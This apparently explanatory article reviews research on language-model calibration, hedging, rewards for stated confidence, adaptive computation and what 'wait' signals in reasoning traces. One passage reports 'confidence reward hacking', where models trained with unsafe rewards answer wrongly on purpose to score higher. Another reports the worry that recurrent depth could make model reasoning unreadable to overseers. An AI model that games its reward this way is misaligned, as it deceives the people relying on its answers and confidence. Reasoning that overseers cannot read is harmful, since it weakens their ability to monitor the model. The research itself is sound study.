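Sycophancy, chatbots' known tendency to agree with their users too readily, would have produced the opposite result. The models' confidence was too high in both cases. Only one of the four options to a question can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

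Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat an answer as more likely to be correct because they produced it. Another possible explanation is that the assistant's turns in tuning conversations mostly contain good answers, so a model could learn that text in those turns is usually right.

The finding suggests copying the model's answer into a user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. This remedy requires no training, and it also lowered confidence and calibration error on questions without listed options. But it may help users less than the figures imply. The models were overconfident and most of the options were wrong, so almost any general drop in confidence would have improved the calibration scores. The test doesn't show that the lower confidence numbers separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

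### Training hedges to match repeated answers

Developers can also train a model to hedge according to how consistently it answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their method faithful uncertainty tuning. It has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each of several thousand questions from the model.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
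3. Look up this share in a table of hedges based on studies of how people interpret them, and add the hedge to the answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

Suppose seven of the ten answers are 1912, two are 1913 and one is 1908. Each "1912" matches six of the other nine answers, a share of 0.67, which the table converts to "likely". Each "1913" matches one of the other nine (0.11) and becomes "almost impossible", while "1908" matches none and becomes "impossible". All ten answers go into the training data, so the model should keep giving each year about as often as before. Tao's group, by contrast, assigned a single level of certainty to each question.

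The researchers scored how closely the hedges matched internal confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and a model that always sounded certain would get 0.5. They averaged the scores within ten bands of internal confidence and then across the bands, so that the most common level of confidence would not dominate the result. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 13B on PopQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

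| Version | Match between hedges and internal confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 23.6% |
| Original model, told to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 24.9% |
| Tuned, hedge at the end of the answer | 0.73 | 23.1% |
| Tuned, hedge worked into the sentence | 0.78 | 21.9% |

The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, where the version with hedges in the sentence scored 0.76 and 0.77. Across the three sets, the tuned versions were 0.4 to 3.6 points less accurate than the original model under the same prompt. Creating the training data took only 15 hours and fine-tuning a model took about 2.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

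On PopQA, the version with hedges in the sentence described 34% of its own answers as "impossible" and another 20% as "almost impossible". If ten samples name ten different film directors, each has an agreement score of zero, but any of them might still be right. A reader told that "it is impossible that" someone directed a film would take this as a denial, when the model's samples had only disagreed. A hedge such as "this is only a guess" would describe that disagreement better.

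### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for the accuracy of its confidence as well as its answer. Developers of reasoning models often use an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A program then checks the answer and calculates

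$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
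| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average is highest when the model states 60%. In general, if an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards stating the true probability. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also gets a higher average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

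Training with this reward in effect gives the model the test with penalties at every level of penalty at once. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward by averaging over all thresholds. Suppose that at threshold $t$ the model answers only if its stated confidence $q$ is above $t$, and that a right answer earns $2(1-t)$ points while a wrong one loses $2t$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer scores $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$, as in the formula above.

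Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
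| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers and its AUROC was no better than chance, as one would expect from a model that states 100% for every answer. Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other questions the error was still 0.21, so a user couldn't rely on the model's stated confidence. The average probability of the answer's tokens had a slightly higher AUROC on the trained task (0.72), but it was badly calibrated. The method requires questions whose answers a program can check, and it trains the model to state numbers, not to choose hedge words.

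If a reward gives calibration too much weight, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. If the reward were the Brier score alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They show that a reward of $c - k(q-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and $q$ is the stated confidence, is safe only if the weight $k$ is no greater than 1. With a weight of 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence scores −0.12 on average, which is still less than 0. In their experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards exploited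 this loophole on some questions.

A simpler alternative is to give a fixed reward for "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The developer has to choose the size of the reward, which determines how many right answers the model gives up.

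### What developers ask for and report

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which cites the December 2025 version, calls this ranking vague, although three of its four authors did the work at OpenAI. The ranking doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, the ranking allows a penalty of either 1 or 9 points for a wrong answer, but the first implies a confidence threshold of 50% and the second 90%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on tests of that model, uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 50%.

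Scoring models on accuracy alone can favour guessing, as results from two of OpenAI's own models show. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5 mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that GPT-5 still hallucinates, though significantly less often.

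The 2026 paper also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores, with and without a one-point penalty, and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
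|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, and also 7 right ones. Most users would probably welcome this, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

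Telling the models how the test treated wrong answers helped somewhat. When the prompt offered half a point for "I don't know", which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check and reached 0.30 with it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports results for offers of 75% and 90% of a point, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points. With those offers and no check, all four models answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by always saying "I don't know".

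## Where delay can occur when a language model answers

Answering every question twice, as in that last check, takes about twice the computation, whether the question is easy or hard. Within a single answer, a model can use more computation on a difficult word only if it first produces extra tokens, or if its design lets it repeat some of its steps.

### The same work for every token

Most language models are transformers, networks made of a fixed stack of layers. Text passes through the layers in order, and the last one gives the probabilities for the next token. A model with 36 layers runs all 36 whether it produces "the" or "1912". The computation per token increases slowly as the text gets longer, because the model has more earlier tokens to take into account, but it doesn't increase when a token is harder to predict.

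Much of the computation a large model does for each token seems unnecessary. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems from a 72-billion-parameter model, gave smaller models the solution up to each point, and had them predict the next token. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, predicted 92% to 95% of the tokens correctly. But when it wrote whole solutions itself, its accuracy was 54 percentage points below the large model's. A few difficult tokens matter a great deal, but a standard model uses the same amount of computation for them as for the rest.

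The fixed number of layers also limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence. Suppose someone repeatedly turns a twelve-sided die and asks which of its 60 possible orientations it ends up in. Each turn acts on the result of the previous one. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a mathematically equivalent puzzle. Without a reasoning trace, models with two, four and eight layers could follow about the first 8, 30 and 110 turns, respectively. They failed on longer sequences, even though training had shown them the right result after every turn.

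### Reasoning in writing

A reasoning trace avoids this limit because each token a model writes becomes input for the next one. If the model writes down the die's orientation after every turn, it has to work out only one turn at a time. Models that He and colleagues trained to do this were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 turns. When the researchers replaced the trace with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1 in 60).

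Large reasoning models also depend on their traces. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Shuffling the sentences of the trace made almost no difference, since one of them usually stated the answer. When given only the first half of its traces on a harder test, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the problems right, and 38% of the half-traces already contained an answer. The model therefore mostly works out its answer while writing the trace, and largely repeats it afterwards.

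### Pause tokens

Another way to give a model more computation is to add meaningless tokens. Goyal and colleagues introduced these "pause tokens" in 2023. They inserted the tokens at random during training and again between the question and the answer, and ignored the model's output until the last pause. According to *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025), this consistently improved accuracy only when both the initial training and the later fine-tuning included the pauses.

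Pause tokens are a weaker substitute for a reasoning trace. The model can process several of them in parallel, but none records an intermediate result for the next step to use. According to He and colleagues, pause tokens add width but not depth. The added width can help with a problem that splits into independent parts, but not with following a long series of turns.

In Goyal's method, the model has no say in how long it pauses. Galashov's group gave it some control through a special "don't know" output, which postpones the answer by one step. With a single pause available, the training rewards

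$$(1-d)\,t_1 + \gamma\, d\, t_2$$

where $d$ is the probability of "don't know", $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the probabilities of the right token before and after the pause, and $\gamma$ is an optional discount for being slow. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and a pause would raise the probability of the right token from 0.30 to 0.60. Answering at once scores 0.30 and waiting scores 0.59, so the model should wait. If the probability would stay at 0.30, waiting scores slightly less than answering, so the model should answer despite being just as unsure. A strong feeling of knowing prolongs people's memory searches in a similar way.

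The researchers trained versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with up to three pauses after every token.

| Version | Sentence completion | Academic subjects | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 24.7% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Fixed pauses | 24.7% | 52.7% | 53.2% |
| Pauses the model controls | 27.9% | 54.0% | 53.9% |

On the last two tests, most of the gain came from having pauses at all. The sentence-completion scores are close to the 25% that guessing would give, so the improvement there means little.

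The pauses fell in plausible places. In a related model, they were usually long after plural nouns such as "students", which many different words can follow, and short after "isn", which is nearly always the start of "isn't". Galashov and colleagues compare this to readers, who look longer at words that are harder to process. Of all the designs described here, this comes closest to hesitating over a word. But it did not change the response latency, because the program inserted all three pauses after every token and the model only chose which step to answer from.

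### Repeating layers

A model can also gain depth by running the same layers more than once, a design called a looped transformer or recurrent depth. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra storage, but almost doubles the computation. Every token gets two passes, so the model still can't take longer on a harder token.

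Other designs vary the number of passes. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a small component learns to set the number of passes for each token. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) describes a model that learns when to stop repeating its layers for each token. The model performed similarly to a version with a fixed number of passes while using about 10% less computation, and it used more passes on tokens that were hard to predict. The largest version had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

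Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading commercial models. Some safety researchers fear that other companies will take the technique further, until models do most of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka considers the concern exaggerated, because repeating layers adds computation in the same way as making a model larger. But he accepts that a model that does more computation per token may need to write fewer reasoning steps.

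Pachocki has also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In September 2026 he promised more details. Without them, it is unclear whether Astra gives harder tokens more passes, so its use of recurrent depth alone is not evidence that it can hesitate over a word.

### What models can do without a trace

Models have become better at solving problems without writing down any steps. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, from December 2025, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on relatively easy competition mathematics and made it answer immediately. It got 45% of the problems right, and 51% when the prompt contained filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from such filler. The improvement is consistent with the result with the die, because many competition problems include calculations that a model can do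 at the same time.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a trace when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. An informal test of OpenAI's models with reasoning suppressed estimated each model's 50% horizon, the task difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Astra's horizon was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best, and seven times that of GPT-4. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone can't explain the difference between them. Astra may also make more use of each layer because of better training.

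As these abilities improve, an immediate answer becomes weaker evidence that the problem was simple. A newer model may need only a few tokens to solve a problem that took an older model a page of working.

### Tokens that settle in the last layers

Although every token passes through all the layers, the model's prediction may stop changing early for one token and late for another. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used this to measure what they call thinking effort. They converted the numbers inside each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last, and compared them with the model's actual final probabilities. Their measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

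$$D_l = H\!\left(\frac{p_L + p_l}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_l)$$

Here $p_l$ is the set of probabilities at layer $l$, $p_L$ is the set at the final layer, and $H$ is entropy, the measure of spread also used in semantic entropy. The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and largest when they have no likely tokens in common.

A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer is at least 85% of the way through the model, which means layers 31 to 36 in a model with 36 layers. A token that settles at layer 12 does not count, even if its probabilities shift again later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of deep-thinking tokens in the output, so 40 in an output of 200 tokens gives a ratio of 0.2.

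In an example from one of OpenAI's open models, words such as "and" and "is" settled early. Tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late, as did the answer, at least the first time it appeared.

Chen and colleagues tested eight versions of reasoning models on four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, collecting 25 answers to each question. They sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for other measures.

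| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.69 |
| Best measure of internal confidence | 0.61 |
| Average log probability of the tokens | 0.53 |
| Number of tokens | −0.59 |

These correlations probably look stronger than they would for single answers, because each is based on five averages. The advantage over length is also modest, since preferring shorter answers would give a correlation of 0.59. In two of the 32 combinations of model and question set, a higher deep-thinking ratio went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.66 in the worse case.

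The ratio still helped choose among answers. The researchers drew 48 answers per question, kept the half with the highest ratios in their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. With one model on a 2025 mathematics competition, this method was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens.

Late settling doesn't resemble human hesitation very closely. It causes no delay, since the model runs every layer anyway. It also doesn't show that the model is unsure, because a token can settle in the last layers and still have a probability of 0.99. People tend to be less confident when they take longer to answer, whereas a higher deep-thinking ratio usually went with more correct answers. Chen and colleagues interpret the ratio as a sign of effort, which fits these results better than interpreting it as a sign of doubt.

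### Why response times vary

The time a user waits depends on much more than the model's computation. Leaving aside the network connection, response latency is roughly

$$\text{latency} = \text{queue} + \text{reading the prompt} + \text{tokens} \times \text{seconds per token}$$

The made-up figures below are for the same model giving the same 50-token answer, with the same internal confidence.

| Situation | Queue | Reading the prompt | Writing | Total |
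|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet server | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Busy server | 3.0 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Slower hardware | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Long document in the prompt | 0.1 s | 4.0 s | 1.0 s | 5.1 s |
| Same document, already cached | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Hidden trace of 1,000 tokens first | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 21.0 s | 21.3 s |

Caching stores the results of processing earlier text, so a second question about the same document can get a much faster reply than the first. Many chatbots display the answer as the model writes it, so the user may see the first words long before the reply is complete. Only the last row involves extra work on the problem, and even there a long trace may reflect the number of steps in the task rather than uncertainty.

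Some techniques for saving time make latency depend on the text. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and a large one checks them all at once. The reply appears more slowly where the proposals are wrong. A slow stretch shows that the small model predicted the text badly, but the large one may have given that text a high probability. For example, the text may contain a rare surname that only the large model can predict.

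Routing, which sends easy work to a small model and hard work to a large one, can also make answers to difficult questions slower. Du's group estimated that ideal routing within each answer would have an average latency of 5.12 seconds on MATH-500, compared with 7.59 seconds for the best method based on the small model's confidence, with slightly higher accuracy. This is a potential saving, because their router used advance information about where the small model would agree with the large one, which a real service would not have.

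### Whether models register passing time

A person can notice that an answer is taking a long time and become less sure of it. A model has no clock among its inputs and does no computation between messages. Unless the software adds the time to the prompt, the model receives the same input whether a reply comes after ten seconds or a week.

A model could still estimate time from the amount of text. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot conversations and asked which response had taken longer to generate. They explained in the prompt that the same model had written both at a constant speed, so the longer text was the right choice unless timestamps showed otherwise. The table gives the models' accuracy in four versions of the task.

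| Information in the prompt | Small models | Large models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 67–80% | 84–91% | 88–92% |
| Token counts added | 93–99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Timestamps that agree with length | 77–81% | 94–97% | 99% |
| Token counts, and timestamps that contradict them | 13–16% | 40–49% | 94–99% |

In the last version, the timestamps were meant to determine the answer, but the small models mostly chose the longer text anyway. All the models were judging finished conversations, so the test measures whether they can infer a duration from written evidence, not whether they register time passing while they write.

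The second experiment added remarks such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to questions. Responses were on average 10.6% shorter for common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter for school mathematics and 5.5% shorter for graduate-level science. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets and mostly rose on the hardest, such as from 59.5% to 62.4% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The researchers call this "temporal empathy", but the models may simply have learned that people in a hurry want short answers.

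In the third experiment, a model had to find a hidden bomb on a grid before it exploded. Each token the model wrote used up simulated time (for example, five seconds per 500 tokens), and before every move the prompt stated how much time was left. Two of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B, wrote less as time ran out, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which was brief from the start, changed little. Again, the models that adapted were responding to a number in the prompt.

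Wang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that models can relate amounts of text to durations and can respond to a stated deadline. This is narrower than their conclusion that models have some awareness of passing time. A model can use the length of its own trace as a clue that a problem is hard, because the trace is part of its input, but it can't use its response latency this way because it has no information about the queue or hardware speed.

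## What "wait" and "hmm" signal in reasoning traces

Each word in a reasoning trace becomes part of the model's input, so a "wait" can affect everything the model writes after it. When a person says "wait," they have usually noticed a possible mistake. To find out whether the word means the same in a trace, researchers have tracked its use during training and tested what happens when models can't use it.

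### The "aha moment"

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Words such as "wait" became several times more frequent during training, and DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in which the model began to re-evaluate its earlier steps. Many people have since attributed models' use of "wait" to reinforcement learning.

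In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this account on open models. They had each model solve MATH-500 problems at several checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and counted how often "wait" appeared in any spelling. They called the word near absent if it occurred less than once per 20,000 tokens (0.05 per 1,000).

The base models in 18 reinforcement-learning runs almost never wrote "wait." Training raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its base model scored so low partly because of the prompt format. In the one exception, a model trained from Qwen3-4B, the rate of "wait" rose to 0.29, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait,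 there's a discrepancy here." Kou's group suspects that Qwen3-4B's training text already included reasoning traces.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had a very different effect.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
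| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

Models that rarely write "wait" may still reconsider their steps. In three runs that Kou's group carried out itself, "however" made up at least 99.6% of the sentence openings that could signal a revision. Because the study counts words, it shows that a model can become much more accurate without writing "wait", but it doesn't show that a model can do so without reconsidering its steps. The models also differed in their training data and methods, and the reinforcement-learning runs used models with at most 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is far larger, and the study doesn't establish where its "wait" came from.

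### How "wait" spread in OLMo 3

The rise of "wait" during training is clearest in OLMo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage. After the first stage, text prediction on a large collection of text, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 during mid-training, a second stage of text prediction on selected material that included reasoning traces, and was 4.94 in the finished base model. Reinforcement learning then raised it to a peak of 17.0, before it fell to 12.4 by the end.

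The model's use of "wait" also changed. On one problem, the base model wrote it 10 times and the final model 36 times, in traces of similar length. The base model used it to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"), while the final model also used it to restate values that were already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1.").

This is probably because reinforcement learning makes every token in a successful trace more probable, including a "wait" that changed nothing. The model can therefore learn to write "wait" where there is no error.

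The word "wait" can also disappear during training. Kou's group fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct traces with sentences that began with "Wait", which raised the word's rate to 7.52. After 400 steps of the group's own version of reinforcement learning, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the model did not write "wait" once in about three million tokens. The word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit on answer length, which suggests that the model did not drop it simply because training favoured shorter answers. That was a possible explanation because about half of the model's earlier answers had reached the original limit and earned no reward.

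Sampling temperature also affects how often a model writes "wait". The final OLMo model wrote it 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, while the base model's rate stayed at about 5. A raw count of "wait" is therefore a poor way to compare how much doubt two models express.

### Testing whether "wait" follows errors

A better test is whether the word is more common after a mistake. Kou and colleagues copied the opening steps of correct solutions and inserted one arithmetic error into each copy. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote a revision marker ("wait", "hmm", "actually" and similar expressions) within two sentences.

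This gives two rates. The hit rate, HR, is the share of openings with an error that a marker follows, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the same share for openings without an error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, combines them into two measures:

$$d' = z(\mathrm{HR}) - z(\mathrm{FA}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\mathrm{HR}) + z(\mathrm{FA})]$$

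The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones become negative. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and is zero when the marker is equally common after both. The criterion, $c$, measures the model's overall tendency to write markers, with lower values indicating a stronger tendency.

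Suppose a model writes a marker after 60% of openings with an error and 20% of openings without one. Since $z(0.60)$ is about 0.25 and $z(0.20)$ about −0.84, $d'$ is about 1.1 and $c$ about 0.29. A second model with rates of 80% and 40% has the same $d'$, but its $c$ is about −0.29. The second model separates errors from correct steps equally well but writes markers more often in both cases.

The next table shows how reinforcement learning changed the markers in OLMo 3. The hit rates for "any marker" are calculated from the other published figures.

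| Measure | Any marker, before | Any marker, after | "Wait" only, before | "Wait" only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 57% | 78% | 47% | 74% |
| False-alarm rate | 35% | 38% | 20% | 25% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.11 | −0.24 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

As "wait" became more frequent, its connection to errors became stronger, although the model also wrote more markers after correct steps. Kou's group had predicted that "wait" would lose this connection.

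Even so, most of the model's "wait"s may follow correct steps, because correct steps are usually much more common than errors. If one step in ten contains an error, the rates in the table imply that about 21% of "wait"s before reinforcement learning, and 24% after it, follow an error.

The change also depends on the training. In two OLMo models that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the smaller one and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the larger one, and the criterion changed little. The test covers only simple arithmetic slips, which are probably easier to notice than a wrong overall approach.

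### What happens inside a model before "wait"

A marker that is more common after errors must depend on something in the model's internal activity. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for it in a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from its R1 model. They trained a second network, called a crosscoder, to break the activity in one layer into 32,768 components, or features. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability that the next token would be "wait":

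$$m_j = M - M_{f_j = 0}$$

Here $M$ is the probability of "wait" and $M_{f_j=0}$ is that probability with feature $j$ switched off. If switching a feature off lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.25, the feature's contribution is 0.15. The researchers averaged an approximation of this contribution over 620 traces, each cut off just before its first "wait". They kept the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

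The promoting features tended to be active where the model went back over its steps, while the suppressing features were active in more varied places, such as where the model started again or finished its answer.

To test whether the features have an effect, the researchers strengthened or reversed them while the model looked for three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening some of the features that promote "wait" made the model write the word over and over, and reversing them removed it. Changing other features made the model return to its first approach, repeat that it did not know, or finish early.

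They also strengthened four features, one at a time, and tested the model on 100 MATH-500 problems. The unaltered model had solved 81. It solved 84, 81 and 79 with the three features that suppress "wait", and 61 with the one that promotes it. All four changes made the answers longer, by 21% to 45%, even the three that suppress "wait".

These results show that the activity before a "wait" also affects the reasoning that follows, but not that this activity represents doubt. Artificially strengthening a feature can disrupt a model in other ways, and the study covers only one small model.

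### Before and after the answer settles

If a "wait" leads to useful reconsideration, the model's answer should sometimes change after it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied when the answer becomes fixed. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how probable its answer was. The sentence with the largest increase in this probability is the commitment boundary.

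Suppose the probabilities after six sentences are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. The boundary is the fourth sentence, where the probability rises by 0.75. If the fifth sentence is "Wait, let me double-check", it has almost no effect on the answer.

Real traces often looked like this. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The model reached the boundary after 43% to 68% of the trace, depending on the set of problems, while Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after only 13% to 23%. After the boundary, the models often kept hedging and checking their work, but the answer hardly ever changed.

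The researchers then altered some of the numbers in the traces of gpt-oss-20b. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model could still read the intact beginning when the ending was altered, but had no ending to read when the beginning was altered. The model also does not completely ignore the later part, since changing half the numbers there overturned more than a quarter of the answers.

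Calling the later checks useless also relies partly on hindsight. If a check had found an error and changed the answer, the boundary would probably have come later, and the check would have counted as useful reasoning. Similarly, a person can have good reason to add up a bill twice even if the total stays the same. Scalena and colleagues warn that the later text may have uses that their test can't detect.

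In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) counted how often "wait" came before or after a jump in the probability of the correct answer. They call the word a "rethink" if it comes before the jump, as in "Wait, but actually", and a "recall" if it comes after, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Both kinds were common.

How often a "rethink" preceded progress depended on the model. Hwang's group compared two models built on the same base model and fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, one on about 800,000 examples and the other, s1.1, on about 1,000. s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many "rethinks", but the model trained on more examples was about four times as likely to follow one with a large rise in the probability of the right answer. A model seems to need fewer examples to learn to write "wait" than to learn when to write it. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations,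 so the word itself may not have caused the rise.

### Blocking the words

One way to test whether these words have an effect is to prevent the model from writing them. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that blocks "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words as the model writes. The words were chosen from 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on a mathematics competition. The paper reports that blocking them made reasoning more efficient while keeping performance at an acceptable level.

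Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found a similar result with a small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces. When they made eight expressions less probable, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "okay", accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same at every level of difficulty, and the answers were about 1,000 tokens shorter.

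The researchers attributed 86% of the model's failures without the penalty, and 37% of its failures with it, to excessive reflection or reaching the length limit. Since accuracy hardly changed, the model must have failed more often for other reasons. The penalty seems to have prevented some useful checking as well as some endless checking.

Ding's group also found that one "wait" makes another more likely. When they inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 answers that had none, the probability of another over the next 20 tokens rose about a hundredfold. The starting probability was presumably very low, so this increase need not make a second "wait" likely. But in traces that already contain many, some are probably there because of earlier ones rather than a new problem. In the answers with the most "wait"s, the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared.

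### Evidence that expressing doubt helps

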